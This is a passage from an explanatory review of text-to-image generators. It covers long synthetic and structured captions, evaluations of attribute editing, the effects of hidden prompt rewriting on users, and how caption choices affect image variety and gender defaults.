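- **Objects:** description, location, relative size, shape and colour, texture, orientation and relationship to other objects. People also have fields such as pose, expression and clothing.
- **Lighting:** conditions, direction and shadows.
- **Camera:** depth of field, focus, angle and focal length.
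- **Whole image:** background, composition, colour scheme, mood, style and any visible writing.

The captions average 1,160 tokens and range from 192 to 1,800. The researchers found that vision-language models tend to overrate how attractive an image is, so they added scores from two specialist models.

The form limits how precisely a user can specify objects and their locations. It has room for at most five main objects, and any others go into the background description without their own fields. Locations are phrases such as "top-left", not coordinates.

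### Long captions against short ones

To test the captions, the researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter generators for 100,000 steps on the same 70 million images, one with long structured captions and one with short ones. On 30,000 COCO images, the generator trained on long captions had a better FID, 19.01 against 34.04.

This is a large difference, but FID doesn't measure whether the images followed their prompts or whether a user could change one detail. The researchers also don't state where the short captions came from or what prompts they used in the test. If each generator received prompts in the format it was trained on, the one trained on long captions received far more information about each picture. They also generated the images without classifier-free guidance, so the gap could be different in normal use.

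Long captions take a lot of computation to process. Inside the generator, every text and image token exchanges information with all the others, so the computation grows faster than the number of tokens. Early training uses small images, which can have far fewer tokens than a 1,000-token caption.

The researchers also wanted to use the intermediate layers of a language model, because different layers capture different aspects of the text. An existing approach, which they call TokenFusion, adds the output of an intermediate layer as extra tokens, which doubles the number of text tokens. Their own method, DimFusion, puts that output inside the existing tokens, so the number of tokens doesn't grow. Each token in the generator is a list of numbers. Half of them hold a running encoding of the caption, and the other half hold the output of one layer of the language model. After each block of the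 generator, DimFusion replaces the second half with output from the next layer.

They compared three 1-billion-parameter generators, all trained on long structured captions for 150,000 steps:

| Text encoding | FID | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| T5, final layer only | 36.46 | 1.28 |
| SmolLM3-3B with TokenFusion | 15.90 | 0.80 |
| SmolLM3-3B with DimFusion | 15.58 | 0.50 |

DimFusion matched the quality of TokenFusion in about 60% of the time. The generator trained on long captions with T5 had a slightly worse FID (36.46) than the one trained on short captions with DimFusion (34.04), despite 50% more training steps. The benefit of long captions therefore seems to depend on a text encoder that can use them.

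### Rebuilding an image from its caption

People can compare two pictures more easily than they can check an image against a 1,000-word description. Gutflaish and colleagues therefore use picture comparisons in a test they call Text-as-a-Bottleneck Reconstruction. A captioner describes a real image, and two generators each recreate it from the caption alone. Raters then see the original and both recreations, and choose the recreation that is more similar to the original.

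The test used 60 images from outside FIBO's training data. In a separate test with 150 captions, raters chose the image they preferred. Raters cast more than 5,000 votes across the two tests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won, and the rest were draws.

| Other generator | FIBO closer to original | Other closer | FIBO preferred | Other preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 90.5 | 2.9 | 69.1 | 19.0 |
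| FLUX.1 Dev | 76.9 | 8.0 | 58.6 | 30.4 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 66.4 | 13.9 | 47.5 | 35.1 |
| HiDream-I1 | 88.9 | 4.5 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 59.2 | 22.0 | 42.1 | 40.2 |

FIBO reproduced the original images more closely than all five other models, including two that raters liked about as much as FIBO when they had no original for comparison. A test of general preference would have shown little of FIBO's advantage over HiDream-I1.

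Some of that advantage may come from the format of the captions. The researchers don't state whether they reworded the captions for the other generators, which had not trained on captions in FIBO's format. FLUX.1 Dev would also have cut off about half of a typical FIBO caption because of its 512-token limit. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem when they reconstructed a single photograph, by using one generator for every caption.

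Rebuilding an image is a demanding test of prompt adherence because the generator must use many details of a caption at once. FIBO also did well on more familiar tests. On a version of PRISM-Bench without copyrighted subjects, it scored 87.8 for adherence, against 84.1 for Qwen-Image and 91.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. On GenEval's position prompts it scored 0.80, the highest of the six generators compared, although Qwen-Image did slightly better overall. None of these tests measures whether the rest of the picture stays the same when a user changes one field.

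### FIBO's edits to single attributes

The evidence for single-attribute changes is a set of pictures that the researchers chose. The pictures show 27 edits in nine series, each starting from one generated image. In one series, a black mug turns white, then an apple becomes an orange, then coffee appears in the mug. Other edits change the scene to evening, move the camera overhead or change the words on a sign. For each edit, the researchers changed the structured caption, kept the same seed and generated a new image without giving FIBO the old one.

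The researchers report that changing one attribute "typically affects only the corresponding visual factor", which surprised them because FIBO was never trained on before-and-after pairs. Their pictures show that such edits are possible, but not how often they work, because the researchers don't say how many edits they tried or how they chose which to show.

The pictures also lack a control. Two images that start from the same noise may have similar compositions regardless of which captions the generator trained on. The researchers already had a generator trained on short captions, and making the same edits with it would have shown how much the long captions contributed.

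Other chosen examples use unusual combinations, which are a good test of whether a generator has separated its concepts. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) found that diffusion models often fail when a prompt conflicts with associations in their training data. Gutflaish and colleagues show FIBO succeeding on such prompts, including a bear doing a handstand and a woman writing with a dart, where other generators produced more usual scenes. They give no success rate for these prompts either.

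Bria AI has since released FIBO 1.5, which needs far fewer steps per image. Bria AI's evaluation of it consists of 247 blind comparisons with the first version, again based on the images as a whole.

Editing a caption works best on an image that the generator made, because the user then has both the full caption and the seed. If the image is a photograph, a captioner must first describe it, and anything missing from the description is lost. Bria AI offers a separate editing model for this purpose, which takes both the picture and an instruction.

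### Editing fields and layouts in other systems

Chen and colleagues' system works similarly, except that objects have bounding boxes. The researchers started with two scenes, a cluttered desk and a café at night, and changed an object's position or material, the setting, or the overall style. Their evidence that such edits preserve much of the composition is again a few chosen pictures.

The system can also edit fields automatically. A Gemini model inspects each image and lists its faults, and the prompt-writing model revises the fields responsible. If the faults persist, it may regroup the objects or plan the whole scene again. Allowing up to eight rounds instead of one raised the average score for structural soundness, as judged by GPT-5.4, from 7.60 to 8.26 out of 10. The score covers only the final image, so it doesn't show whether the parts that were already right stayed the same.

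Reve, a company that makes image generators, goes further and makes the picture's layout the main thing users edit. Reve's *The Layout Bet* (2026) describes how its Reve 2.0 model first turns a request into a layout, which is a nested list of elements, and then draws the picture from it. Each element has a location, a size and a description, and can also have a specific colour or a reference image. Users can change the layout directly or give an instruction in ordinary language. They can also supply an existing image for the model to edit.

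Reve tested how well layouts describe real images by rebuilding the images from them. The average CLIP similarity between the original and rebuilt images was 0.865 with no regions in the layout, 0.905 with ten and 0.929 with 50. More than half of the improvement came from the first ten regions, and the last ten added only 0.002. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't say how many images it used.

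Reve promises in its launch announcement that when a user moves a subject or swaps a background, "the rest of the scene adjusts around your edit". Some adjustment is necessary, since a subject's shadow should move with it. But the phrase could equally describe a system that rearranges things the user wanted to keep, and Reve gives no figures for how much an edit leaves unchanged.

### Measuring what stays fixed

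We found no measurements of how much of the image stays fixed when a user changes one field in FIBO, Chen and colleagues' system or Reve 2.0. Researchers who study image editing have suitable methods for this because, as Jeong, Sohn and colleagues point out in *Deconstructing Guidance*, editing requires knowing what to preserve as well as what to modify.

*SliderEdit* (2025) compares each edited image with the original using LPIPS, which measures differences in low-level appearance, and features from the vision model DINOv2, which capture differences in content and structure. *CASL* (2026) uses classifiers to score many attributes before and after an edit, then compares the change in the intended attribute with the changes in the others. This helps prevent a generator from scoring well by ignoring the edit and preserving everything. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses "minimality" to mean that an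 image differs only in the attribute that someone changed.

A developer could apply any of these measures to structured captions by changing one field in a few hundred of them and keeping the seeds the same. For comparison, the developer could repeat the edits with a generator trained on the same images with ordinary prose captions. The choice of measure would matter. *SliderEdit++* (2026) warns that CLIP and similar models are not sensitive enough to small differences to detect unintended changes fully reliably, so they might miss that the mug's handle had turned.

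Pixel-level measures can have the opposite problem. If the user keeps the mug black but moves the light from left to right, the shadows of the mug and the book should switch sides, and the shading of the wall may change too. A correct image would then differ from the original almost everywhere, even though every object stayed in place.

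## What happens when people write short prompts?

Few people will write a 1,000-word prompt for a simple picture, and a generator trained only on long captions handles short prompts badly. Many developers therefore use prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the prompt before it reaches the generator. Rewriting greatly raises benchmark scores, but it also lets the language model make many decisions about the picture.

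### Matching prompts to captions

Zeng and colleagues measured the problem by captioning each ImageNet-22K image twice, once in a detailed paragraph and once in a short sentence. They trained generators on six mixtures of the two caption types and tested each generator with several versions of GenEval's short prompts. In one version, they repeated the prompt several times. In another, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, rewrote the prompt as a descriptive paragraph that kept all the items in the original.

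Each column of the table is one generator, labelled with the share of long captions in its training.

| Test prompts | 0% long | 20% long | 40% long | 60% long | 80% long | 100% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Repeated 4 times | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Repeated 12 times | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Repeated 20 times | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
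| Rewritten | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Rewriting more than quadrupled the score of the generator trained only on long captions. The one trained only on short captions started higher but gained much less.

Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the long-caption generator's score from 0.17 to 0.49, even though repetition adds no information about the picture. The generator could therefore already draw much of what the prompts described, and it failed partly because they were much shorter than its training captions. Rewriting the prompts raised the score by 0.56, compared with 0.32 for repetition. The extra gain presumably came from natural sentences and added detail. Repeating prompts 20 times made them too long for the generator trained on short captions, and its score fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

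Rewriting prompts also helped the generator trained on short captions, even though it made the prompts less like those captions, so a mismatch in length can't fully explain the improvement. A paragraph that states where each object is may also be easier to draw from.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers should train only on long captions and rewrite every prompt, and they built their final model that way. The table supports rewriting prompts better than it supports training only on long captions. Generators trained on 60% or 80% long captions also scored 0.73 with rewritten prompts. On the original prompts, the 60% version scored 0.37, more than twice as much as the version trained only on long captions. By these figures, including some short captions doesn't lower scores when a developer rewrites prompts, and it raises them when nobody does. The test used one image collection and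 relied on GenEval, which the researchers warn may not match human judgment.

RECAP, the earlier Google experiment, seems to contradict this, since its generator handled short prompts well after training on long captions. But those captions were only one or two sentences long, and the generator had already trained on a large amount of short alt-text.

### From GPT-4's expansions to trained prompt writers

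Betker and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023. They used GPT-4 to "upsample" short prompts into long ones so that DALL-E 3 would receive text like its training captions.

In the examples, GPT-4 changed the content of prompts as well as their length. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a large bird swooping towards a scarecrow that appears to tremble, which turns an unusual relationship into poses that a generator can draw. GPT-4 also worked out that a badly misspelled prompt described a small vessel propelled by oars, sails or an engine, then added a serene lake, warm sunlight and birds. Correcting the spelling would help any user, but the lake and the birds weren't in the prompt, and a user who had imagined a boat in a storm would have to ask again.

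Expanding DrawBench prompts with GPT-4 helped DALL-E 3 more than it helped DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion XL. This fits the idea that training on long captions makes a generator depend more on long prompts, although the three models differ in many other ways.

Structured captions make the job harder for the language model that writes the prompts. If a user's request mentions only a mug, the model has to fill in positions, lighting, camera settings and everything else in the caption. Chen and colleagues tested how much the results depend on this step by keeping one Qwen-Image generator fixed and changing only the language model. They used six Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 billion and 397 billion parameters, none of them trained for the task.

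When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the score on GenEval++, a test of basic prompt adherence, rose from 46.4% with the smallest model to 86.8% with the largest. The generator stayed the same, so the 40-point difference came entirely from the text the models wrote. Some of that difference arose because the smallest model often got stuck in a loop before it finished a valid caption. Reasoning improved the results at every size except the smallest.

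Even the largest model wrote captions with too little visual detail, and the resulting images often looked too simple, especially for complex scenes and infographics. Chen and colleagues therefore trained it in three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The researchers treated an image's original caption as the user's request and the full structured record of that image as the answer. Many different records could fit one request, so the model learned which objects, positions and lighting are plausible for it.
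- **Learning to reason:** A vision-language model that could see the image wrote out the steps from the request to the record. A Gemini model rejected reasoning that gave away details of the image without a justification that someone could reach from the request. The prompt writer then learned from the remaining examples without seeing the images.
- **Practice with feedback:** The prompt writer wrote its own captions and the generator drew them. A verifier accepted only those whose images matched the request, held together structurally and looked good. On the accepted ones, a teacher model that could see the original image supplied a target for every token.

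The last stage minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid c_{<t},u,x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_{<t},u)\big)\Big].$$

Here u is the user's request, x is the original image, and c is the T-token text that the prompt writer produced. The teacher π* and the prompt writer π_θ each give probabilities for the next token. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

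The prompt writer can't see x, so it can't match the teacher on every image. The best it can do is average the teacher's probabilities over all the images that fit the request and the text so far. If 30% of the images that fit "a mug on a table" show a red mug, an ideal prompt writer gives "red" a probability of about 0.3 when it names the mug's colour. It fills in missing details based on similar training images because it has no other evidence of what the user has in mind.

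The table shows how each stage changed the results. GPT-5.4 scored structure and alignment (how well the image matches the request) out of 10. The last column gives wins minus losses against the untrained model, as a percentage of 150 prompts.

| Training of the prompt writer | DPG-Bench | Structure | Alignment | Net preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.42 | 4.86 | 8.31 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.61 | 6.27 | 8.47 | 23.3 |
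| … plus learning to reason | 89.84 | 6.75 | 8.36 | 28.7 |
| … plus practice with feedback | 90.71 | 7.60 | 9.05 | 42.0 |

Training improved the pictures' structure, or how coherent they were, by 2.7 points. Their alignment with the request was already fairly good and improved by 0.7 points. In the second stage, structure improved but alignment fell slightly.

Allowing up to eight rounds of drawing, judging and revising, instead of one, raised the trained prompt writer's alignment score a little further, from 9.05 to 9.31. Nearly all of the gain came within four rounds, and requests took 2.3 rounds on average. Without training, the prompt writer reached a structure score of 6.11 after up to eight rounds, well below the 7.60 that the trained version scored on its first attempt.

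The judge in this loop receives the request and the image, but it has no more information than the prompt writer about what the user wanted. It can detect that a requested mug is missing. But if the user wanted a plain wall behind the mug and didn't say so, a picture of the mug in a cosy kitchen can still pass.

### Who chooses the missing details?

With rewriting, the images that a request u can produce have the distribution

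$$p(x\mid u)=\sum_c \pi(c\mid u)\,p(x\mid c),$$

where π(c | u) is the probability that the prompt writer turns the request into the caption c. The user controls u, while the prompt writer's habits determine the rest of the text.

Even without prompt rewriting, the generator, not the user, chooses the details missing from a short prompt. But a model that rewrites prompts may tend to choose different details than the generator would, and it may also change something the user did state.

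Hidden rewriting can also make it harder to change one detail at a time. Suppose someone changes "black mug" to "white mug" and keeps the same random seed. If the system rewrites the new prompt into a new paragraph, the table and the lighting may change too. The user can't tell whether the generator or the rewritten prompt caused this.

### Copying a picture with and without rewriting

In December 2023, for *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues showed each participant one of 15 target images, such as a stock photograph or an abstract painting, and asked them to copy it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

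The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting by GPT-4, or to a "verbatim" version of DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 instructed to leave the prompt alone. Participants didn't know which system they were using or that it might change their prompts. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target.

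People whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 verbatim produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the difference grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words weren't padding.

The researchers later ran each group's prompts through both generators to separate the effect of the better generator from that of the better prompts.

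| Change | Difference in similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users' prompts, drawn by DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users' prompts instead of DALL-E 2 users', both drawn by DALL-E 3 | +0.0079 |
| Both changes together | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users' prompts instead of DALL-E 2 users', both drawn by DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

The better generator accounted for 51% of the gain, and the prompts that people had adapted to it accounted for the other 49%. People had seen that DALL-E 3 could use more detail, and they supplied it. They hadn't simply become better at describing pictures, because the same prompts gave no clear advantage on DALL-E 2. Participants who performed poorly gained more from the better generator than those who performed well, but there was no clear difference in how much the two groups gained from adapting their prompts.

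With the usual hidden rewriting, people using DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069. Rewriting erased 58% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

### How far the result goes

The experiment can't show how much recaptioning helps users, because the 51% reflects every difference between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, not only their training captions. The finding about rewriting prompts doesn't have this problem, because both groups used the same DALL-E 3 generator.

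GPT-4 still modified 59% of the prompts in the verbatim group. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between the original and final prompts was 77 in the verbatim group and 44 in the other. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and switching rewriting off completely might have helped people even more.

The 58% may also combine two kinds of harm. Rewriting a prompt can directly make the copy worse, and it can make learning harder because people see the effects of words they didn't write. Running the rewriting group's prompts through DALL-E 3 without rewriting would have helped separate the two, but the researchers ran this kind of test only for the other two groups.

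CLIP similarity is an imperfect measure of how good a copy is, but Jahani and colleagues repeated their analyses with DreamSim, which was designed to match human perception better, and got consistent results. The estimate for adapted prompts is less certain than the one for the generator (p = 0.024, compared with p < 0.00000001), and it comes from an exploratory analysis done months after the experiment. The researchers also studied only a single session with 2023 models, and a newer prompt-writing model may be much better at leaving a user's wording intact.

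### Vague requests and exact ones

Rewriting helped in Zeng and colleagues' test but did harm in this one, largely because the tasks differed. GenEval checks only what the prompt states, so a rewriter can invent other details without losing points. When someone is trying to copy a picture, any detail the rewriter invents could be wrong.

Suppose the target shows a red mug against a plain grey wall, and the prompt mentions the mug but not the wall. Without a rewriter, the generator might draw a plain wall 40% of the time. If the rewriter tends to add cosy kitchens and specifies a plain wall only 10% of the time, the chance of matching the background falls to 10%. Both versions would get full marks on GenEval for the red mug.

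If the rewriter in this example had asked for plain walls 40% of the time, its additions would not have made the results worse on average, because the generator would have had to fill in the missing details anyway. Added detail does harm when it fits the user's intention less well than what the generator would have filled in, or when it contradicts something the user wrote. Because GPT-4 generally rewrites prompts to make images more detailed and attractive, it could cause both problems when someone is trying to copy a plain stock photograph.

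In 2023, DALL-E 3 users could get closer to the target with lighter rewriting, partly because they wrote longer prompts themselves. Whether rewriting helps also depends on the generator's training. If a generator was trained only on long captions, like the one that scored 0.17, a user who gives it a five-word prompt may be worse off without rewriting, even if the request is exact. Training on captions of several lengths would reduce the need for rewriting, and some developers also vary caption length to avoid bland images.

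A prompt writer could add detail freely to "a mug" but very little to a paragraph that already specifies the scene. But a prompt's length is only a rough guide to what the user wants. A designer who types "a red mug on a white background" may want nothing else in the picture.

### What users can see and switch off

Unlike Jahani's participants, developers who use OpenAI's current image tool can see the rewritten prompts. According to OpenAI's documentation, the main language model automatically revises each prompt, and the tool returns the revised text along with the image.

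In OpenAI's example, the request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which is one reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase. It also describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style", neither of which was in the request.

The documented tool options cover size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to create or edit an image, but none turns off the revision. Developers can instead call an image model directly through OpenAI's separate Image API. But they can't assume it always uses their exact words, because OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists an optional field for a revised prompt there too. The developer's application determines whether the person who typed the request sees the revised text.

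The newest models also make some of these choices after they receive the prompt. A "complexity" setting, which is high by default, controls how much the image model plans before it draws. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends high complexity for prompts that leave design decisions open and low complexity for changing a single detail. It says the setting may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style. OpenAI's image generation guide warns that higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes".

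The prompting guide illustrates the complexity setting with a request for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The request doesn't mention any writing, but all three example images include a sign reading "CHAMPIONS". The trophy has a crown at low complexity and a laurel wreath at medium, where crests also appear on the shirts. At high complexity, the sign is in the stands instead of the foreground. With only one image at each level, some of these differences may be due to chance.

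Developers can lower the complexity setting, but OpenAI says these models don't support reasoning summaries, so the planning is harder to inspect than a revised prompt. FIBO's structured captions and Reve's layouts give users more control by letting them read and change the added details before generating the picture again.

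## Do synthetic captions make images more uniform or more biased?

Training on long synthetic captions can make a generator fill in the details missing from a short prompt in much the same way every time. Captions also affect whether the generator shows a baker or engineer as a man or a woman when the prompt doesn't say, though the training images matter at least as much. The best evidence on both points comes from *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (2025), in which Brack, Katakol and colleagues trained one generator repeatedly on the same images with different captions.

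### One set of images, many sets of captions

The researchers started from Stable Diffusion 1.1, an early generator already trained on web captions. They trained copies of it for four passes over one million attractive LAION images, always in the same order. At 2,048 images per step, this added only about 1,950 training steps. All the captions fit within the generator's 77-token limit.

One copy used the original LAION captions. Three used long captions written by LLaVA-Next with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Next with 34 billion, and the stronger InternVL2 with 76 billion. The researchers then had InternVL2 write captions of about 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, or of a random length for each image. They also tried more random wording, a new caption on each pass, and captions in the style of 20 characters, such as a photographer or a poet.

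To test the copies, Brack and colleagues took 1,085 short prompts from existing collections and had GPT-4o expand each into three increasingly detailed versions, giving four sets of prompts and 4,340 in total. For example, "A yellow book and a red vase" gains a patterned cover, then a sunlit table, then a library in the background. Each copy generated ten images per prompt. The researchers measured prompt adherence with PickScore, which predicts human preferences, and attractiveness with a classifier from LAION. They measured variety with LPIPS, as the difference between images from the same prompt.

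Captions from stronger captioners gave better adherence. InternVL2's long captions improved PickScore at every prompt length, while LLaVA's made the generator worse on the shortest prompts than it had been before the extra training. The supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* also gives VQAScore results on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench:

| Training captions | VQAScore |
|---|---|
| Original LAION | 0.602 |
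| Long, from InternVL2 | 0.658 |
| Random length | 0.650 |
| Random length, new caption each pass | 0.655 |
| Random length, written as characters | 0.631 |

Random lengths kept most of the gain from long captions, while writing as characters lost about half of it.

### Bland images from short prompts

Every copy produced more attractive images than the original model, as one would expect after training on attractive pictures, but the copy trained on LAION's noisy captions improved the most. The copy trained on InternVL2's long captions fell furthest behind on the shortest prompts, where it often produced plain grey backgrounds and nearly identical images.

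Brack and colleagues describe this copy's variety as drastically lower, but their chart of changes from the original model spans only 0.05 on the LPIPS scale, and they report no human ratings of variety. A generator can also score higher on such measures by sometimes leaving out the requested object, which makes its pictures more varied. In *GRADE* (2024), a study of variety in 12 generators, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues found that models which missed the requested object more often tended to score as more diverse.

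Brack and colleagues suggest that a small model has to trade how attractive its images are against how closely they follow the prompt. With noisy captions, it can lower its loss mostly by learning how the images look, while detailed captions make it learn what the words mean. They tested only one size of generator, so they can't show that a larger one would avoid the trade-off.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation either, because varying caption length at random eased the trade-off without making the model larger. The copy trained on these captions had the best PickScores, closed much of the gap in attractiveness and lost less variety. Training on captions of about five words also gave attractive images, but the generator then followed detailed prompts less well. Making the wording more random helped slightly.

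### Where the defaults come from

As with the mugs, an ideal generator fills in an omitted detail from the training images whose captions also omitted it. Suppose a share p(a) of the images of some subject have version a of a detail, and a share s_a of those images' captions mention it. If captions otherwise read alike, then the generator produces version a from a prompt that omits the detail with probability

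$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,(1-s_a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,(1-s_b)}.$$

What a model generates by default therefore depends on both what the images show and what their captions omit. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that LAION captions state the gender in 68% of images of female mechanics, but only 30% of images of male ones. If 10 of every 100 mechanics pictured were women, the captions that omit gender would cover about 3 women and 63 men. The prompt "mechanic" would then produce a woman less than 5% of the time, about half of women's share of the images.

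Seshadri and colleagues saw this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Women made up 25% of the engineers in its training images but only 10% of the engineers it generated. Their share was also 10% in the training images whose captions didn't mention gender. Across 62 occupations, the model appeared to exaggerate gender imbalances by 12.6 percentage points. The figure fell to 4.4 points when the researchers compared its output only with training images whose captions omitted gender and resembled the prompts.

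Rassin and colleagues found the same pattern for attributes such as shape and colour. They prompted three early versions of Stable Diffusion with LAION captions that omitted an attribute. The frequencies of the attribute's values in the generated images correlated with those in the captions' original images at 0.73 to 0.88. With newly written prompts, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.72.

If long synthetic captions always state the background, however, each s_a equals 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The generator has learned what "grey background" and "library" mean, but it has no training examples of what to draw when the text mentions neither. Brack and colleagues think it then draws the most generic option. Random caption lengths would help because the short captions would supply the missing examples.

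The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The formula doesn't imply that an untrained default must be bland, and the short prompts may have caused trouble because of their length alone. Zeng and colleagues' generator improved greatly when they merely repeated its prompts. Adding short captions to the training data would fix either problem. Repeating the short prompts and measuring variety again would help distinguish the two, but Brack and colleagues didn't report doing so. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, also used synthetic experiments and theory to argue that generators have difficulty generalising across prompts of different complexity.

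Factors other than captions also affect how varied a generator's images are. Rassin and colleagues scored each generator's variety from 0 to 1, where 0 means an attribute always takes the same value and 1 means all its values are equally common. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.64, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Dev both scored 0.47. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained partly on synthetic captions, but the models also differ in size, architecture and training images. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.59 and its faster version, SDXL-Turbo, scored 0.52, so methods for speeding up a generator may also reduce variety.

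Rassin and colleagues attribute low variety to captions with too little detail, whereas Brack and colleagues attribute it to captions with too much. The two findings are compatible. In Rassin's caption test, the early generators' images varied about as much as their training images, so these generators had mostly copied a limited range. The test didn't include the newer generators and can't explain why their images vary even less.

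### People whom the prompt doesn't describe

Brack and colleagues also generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used a classifier to label the people as men or women. Men made up 68% of the people in the training images for these occupations and 52% of the people in the original generator's images.

| Training captions | Men in captions (%) | Men in generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
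| Original LAION | 41 | 62 |
| Long synthetic | 68 | 70 |
| Random-length synthetic | 67 | 70 |

With the same images, changing the captions shifted the share of men by eight percentage points. But the generator didn't simply copy the proportions in its captions. The share of men in the pictures rose from 52% to 62% even though the LAION captions mentioned men less often than women.

The formula offers a partial explanation. If the 41% counts only people whose gender the captions state, the people without a stated gender must be more than 68% male, which would push the default towards men. But by that reasoning, the LAION copy should have drawn the most men of the three, and it drew the fewest. The short training may not have fully replaced the original model's tendencies.

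Some defaults had little connection to the new data. Fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions were men, compared with about 80% in the generated images. The researchers note that the training set contained few psychologists. In their supplement, they suggest that the training images are the main influence on gender balance, but conclude that neither images nor captions alone can predict it.

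InternVL2's captions closely matched the gender balance of the images, but other captioners can distort it. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues compared short human captions of COCO photographs with three kinds of enriched caption that language or vision-language models wrote or expanded.

| Captions | Average tokens | Objects mentioned (%) | Captions with an absent object (%) | Wrong gender (%) | Gender-clue score |
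|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 44.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 14.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 61.7 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 17.4 |

The human captions score zero in the last three columns because they are the reference. The gender-clue score (LIC) measures how much more easily a classifier can guess a person's gender from the enriched captions than from the human ones. Hirota and colleagues treat a higher score as more stereotyping, but a long caption that accurately describes someone's clothes would also help the classifier. Length also inflates the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image. ShareGPT4V's error rate per object mentioned was 5.7%.

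Captions can also omit different details for men and women. ShareGPT4V captions mentioned visible handbags much more reliably when the person pictured was a man, while human captions showed almost no difference. By the formula, a generator trained on the enriched captions could include handbags in pictures of "a woman" more often than in pictures of "a man", even if men and women carried them equally often in the training images.

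Hirota and colleagues didn't train image generators, so their work doesn't show whether synthetic captions make generated images more biased. They trained captioners, and the one trained on ShareGPT4V mentioned an absent object in 21.5% of its captions, compared with 4.7% for the one trained on human captions. The gender-clue score rose in some cases but fell from 17.4 to 14.3 for ShareGPT4V. A developer who used such a captioner to label new images would still pass many of these faults on to the new captions.

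### How Krea tries to keep variety

In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues at Krea, a company that makes image generators for creative work, complain that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks. They try to avoid this at several stages, but the report is the company's own account and gives no measurements of variety.

The team doesn't favour images with high aesthetic scores in the main training data, because these scores can penalise deliberate choices such as motion blur. They also exclude AI-generated images. A captioner first writes a long caption, and a cheaper language model then rewrites it in many lengths and formats. Most training uses long captions, which the team found made the generator learn faster, but short and medium ones appear throughout. This resembles what Brack and colleagues recommend.

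Krea's generator also tended to draw flat-coloured backgrounds. The team traced this to certain training images and filtered them out. Brack's experiment used the same training images with different captions, so the captions must have made the difference there, but in general either images or captions can cause plain backgrounds.

The prompt rewriter can narrow the output even if the generator doesn't. Krea trains its rewriter with rewards for attractive images, and found that the rewriter tended to settle on one safe style, so the team added a reward for variety. The rewriter expands the same prompt several times, the generator makes images from the expanded prompts, and the vision model DINOv3 measures how different the images are. When the researchers reduced the weight of this reward too far, variety quickly collapsed, so they kept the reward active throughout training.

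Other parts of the process tend to have the opposite effect. Late in training, Krea trains its generator on a small set of highly attractive images, then rewards it mainly for general aesthetic appeal. Without figures, we can't tell how much variety remains.

### Can a fuller prompt override the default?

Image generators can produce most everyday details when a prompt asks for them. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures what a generator does by default separately from what it can do on request. It uses 930 prompts about 30 common subjects that leave particular attributes unstated, and 14,641 versions that each add one, such as "glass" for a table. A vision model scored the images. The default score is 1 when all versions of an attribute are equally common. The request score measures how much more strongly the requested version appears than the alternatives, so it isn't a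 success rate.

| Generator | Default variety | Response to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Meta's internal model | 0.802 | 0.315 |
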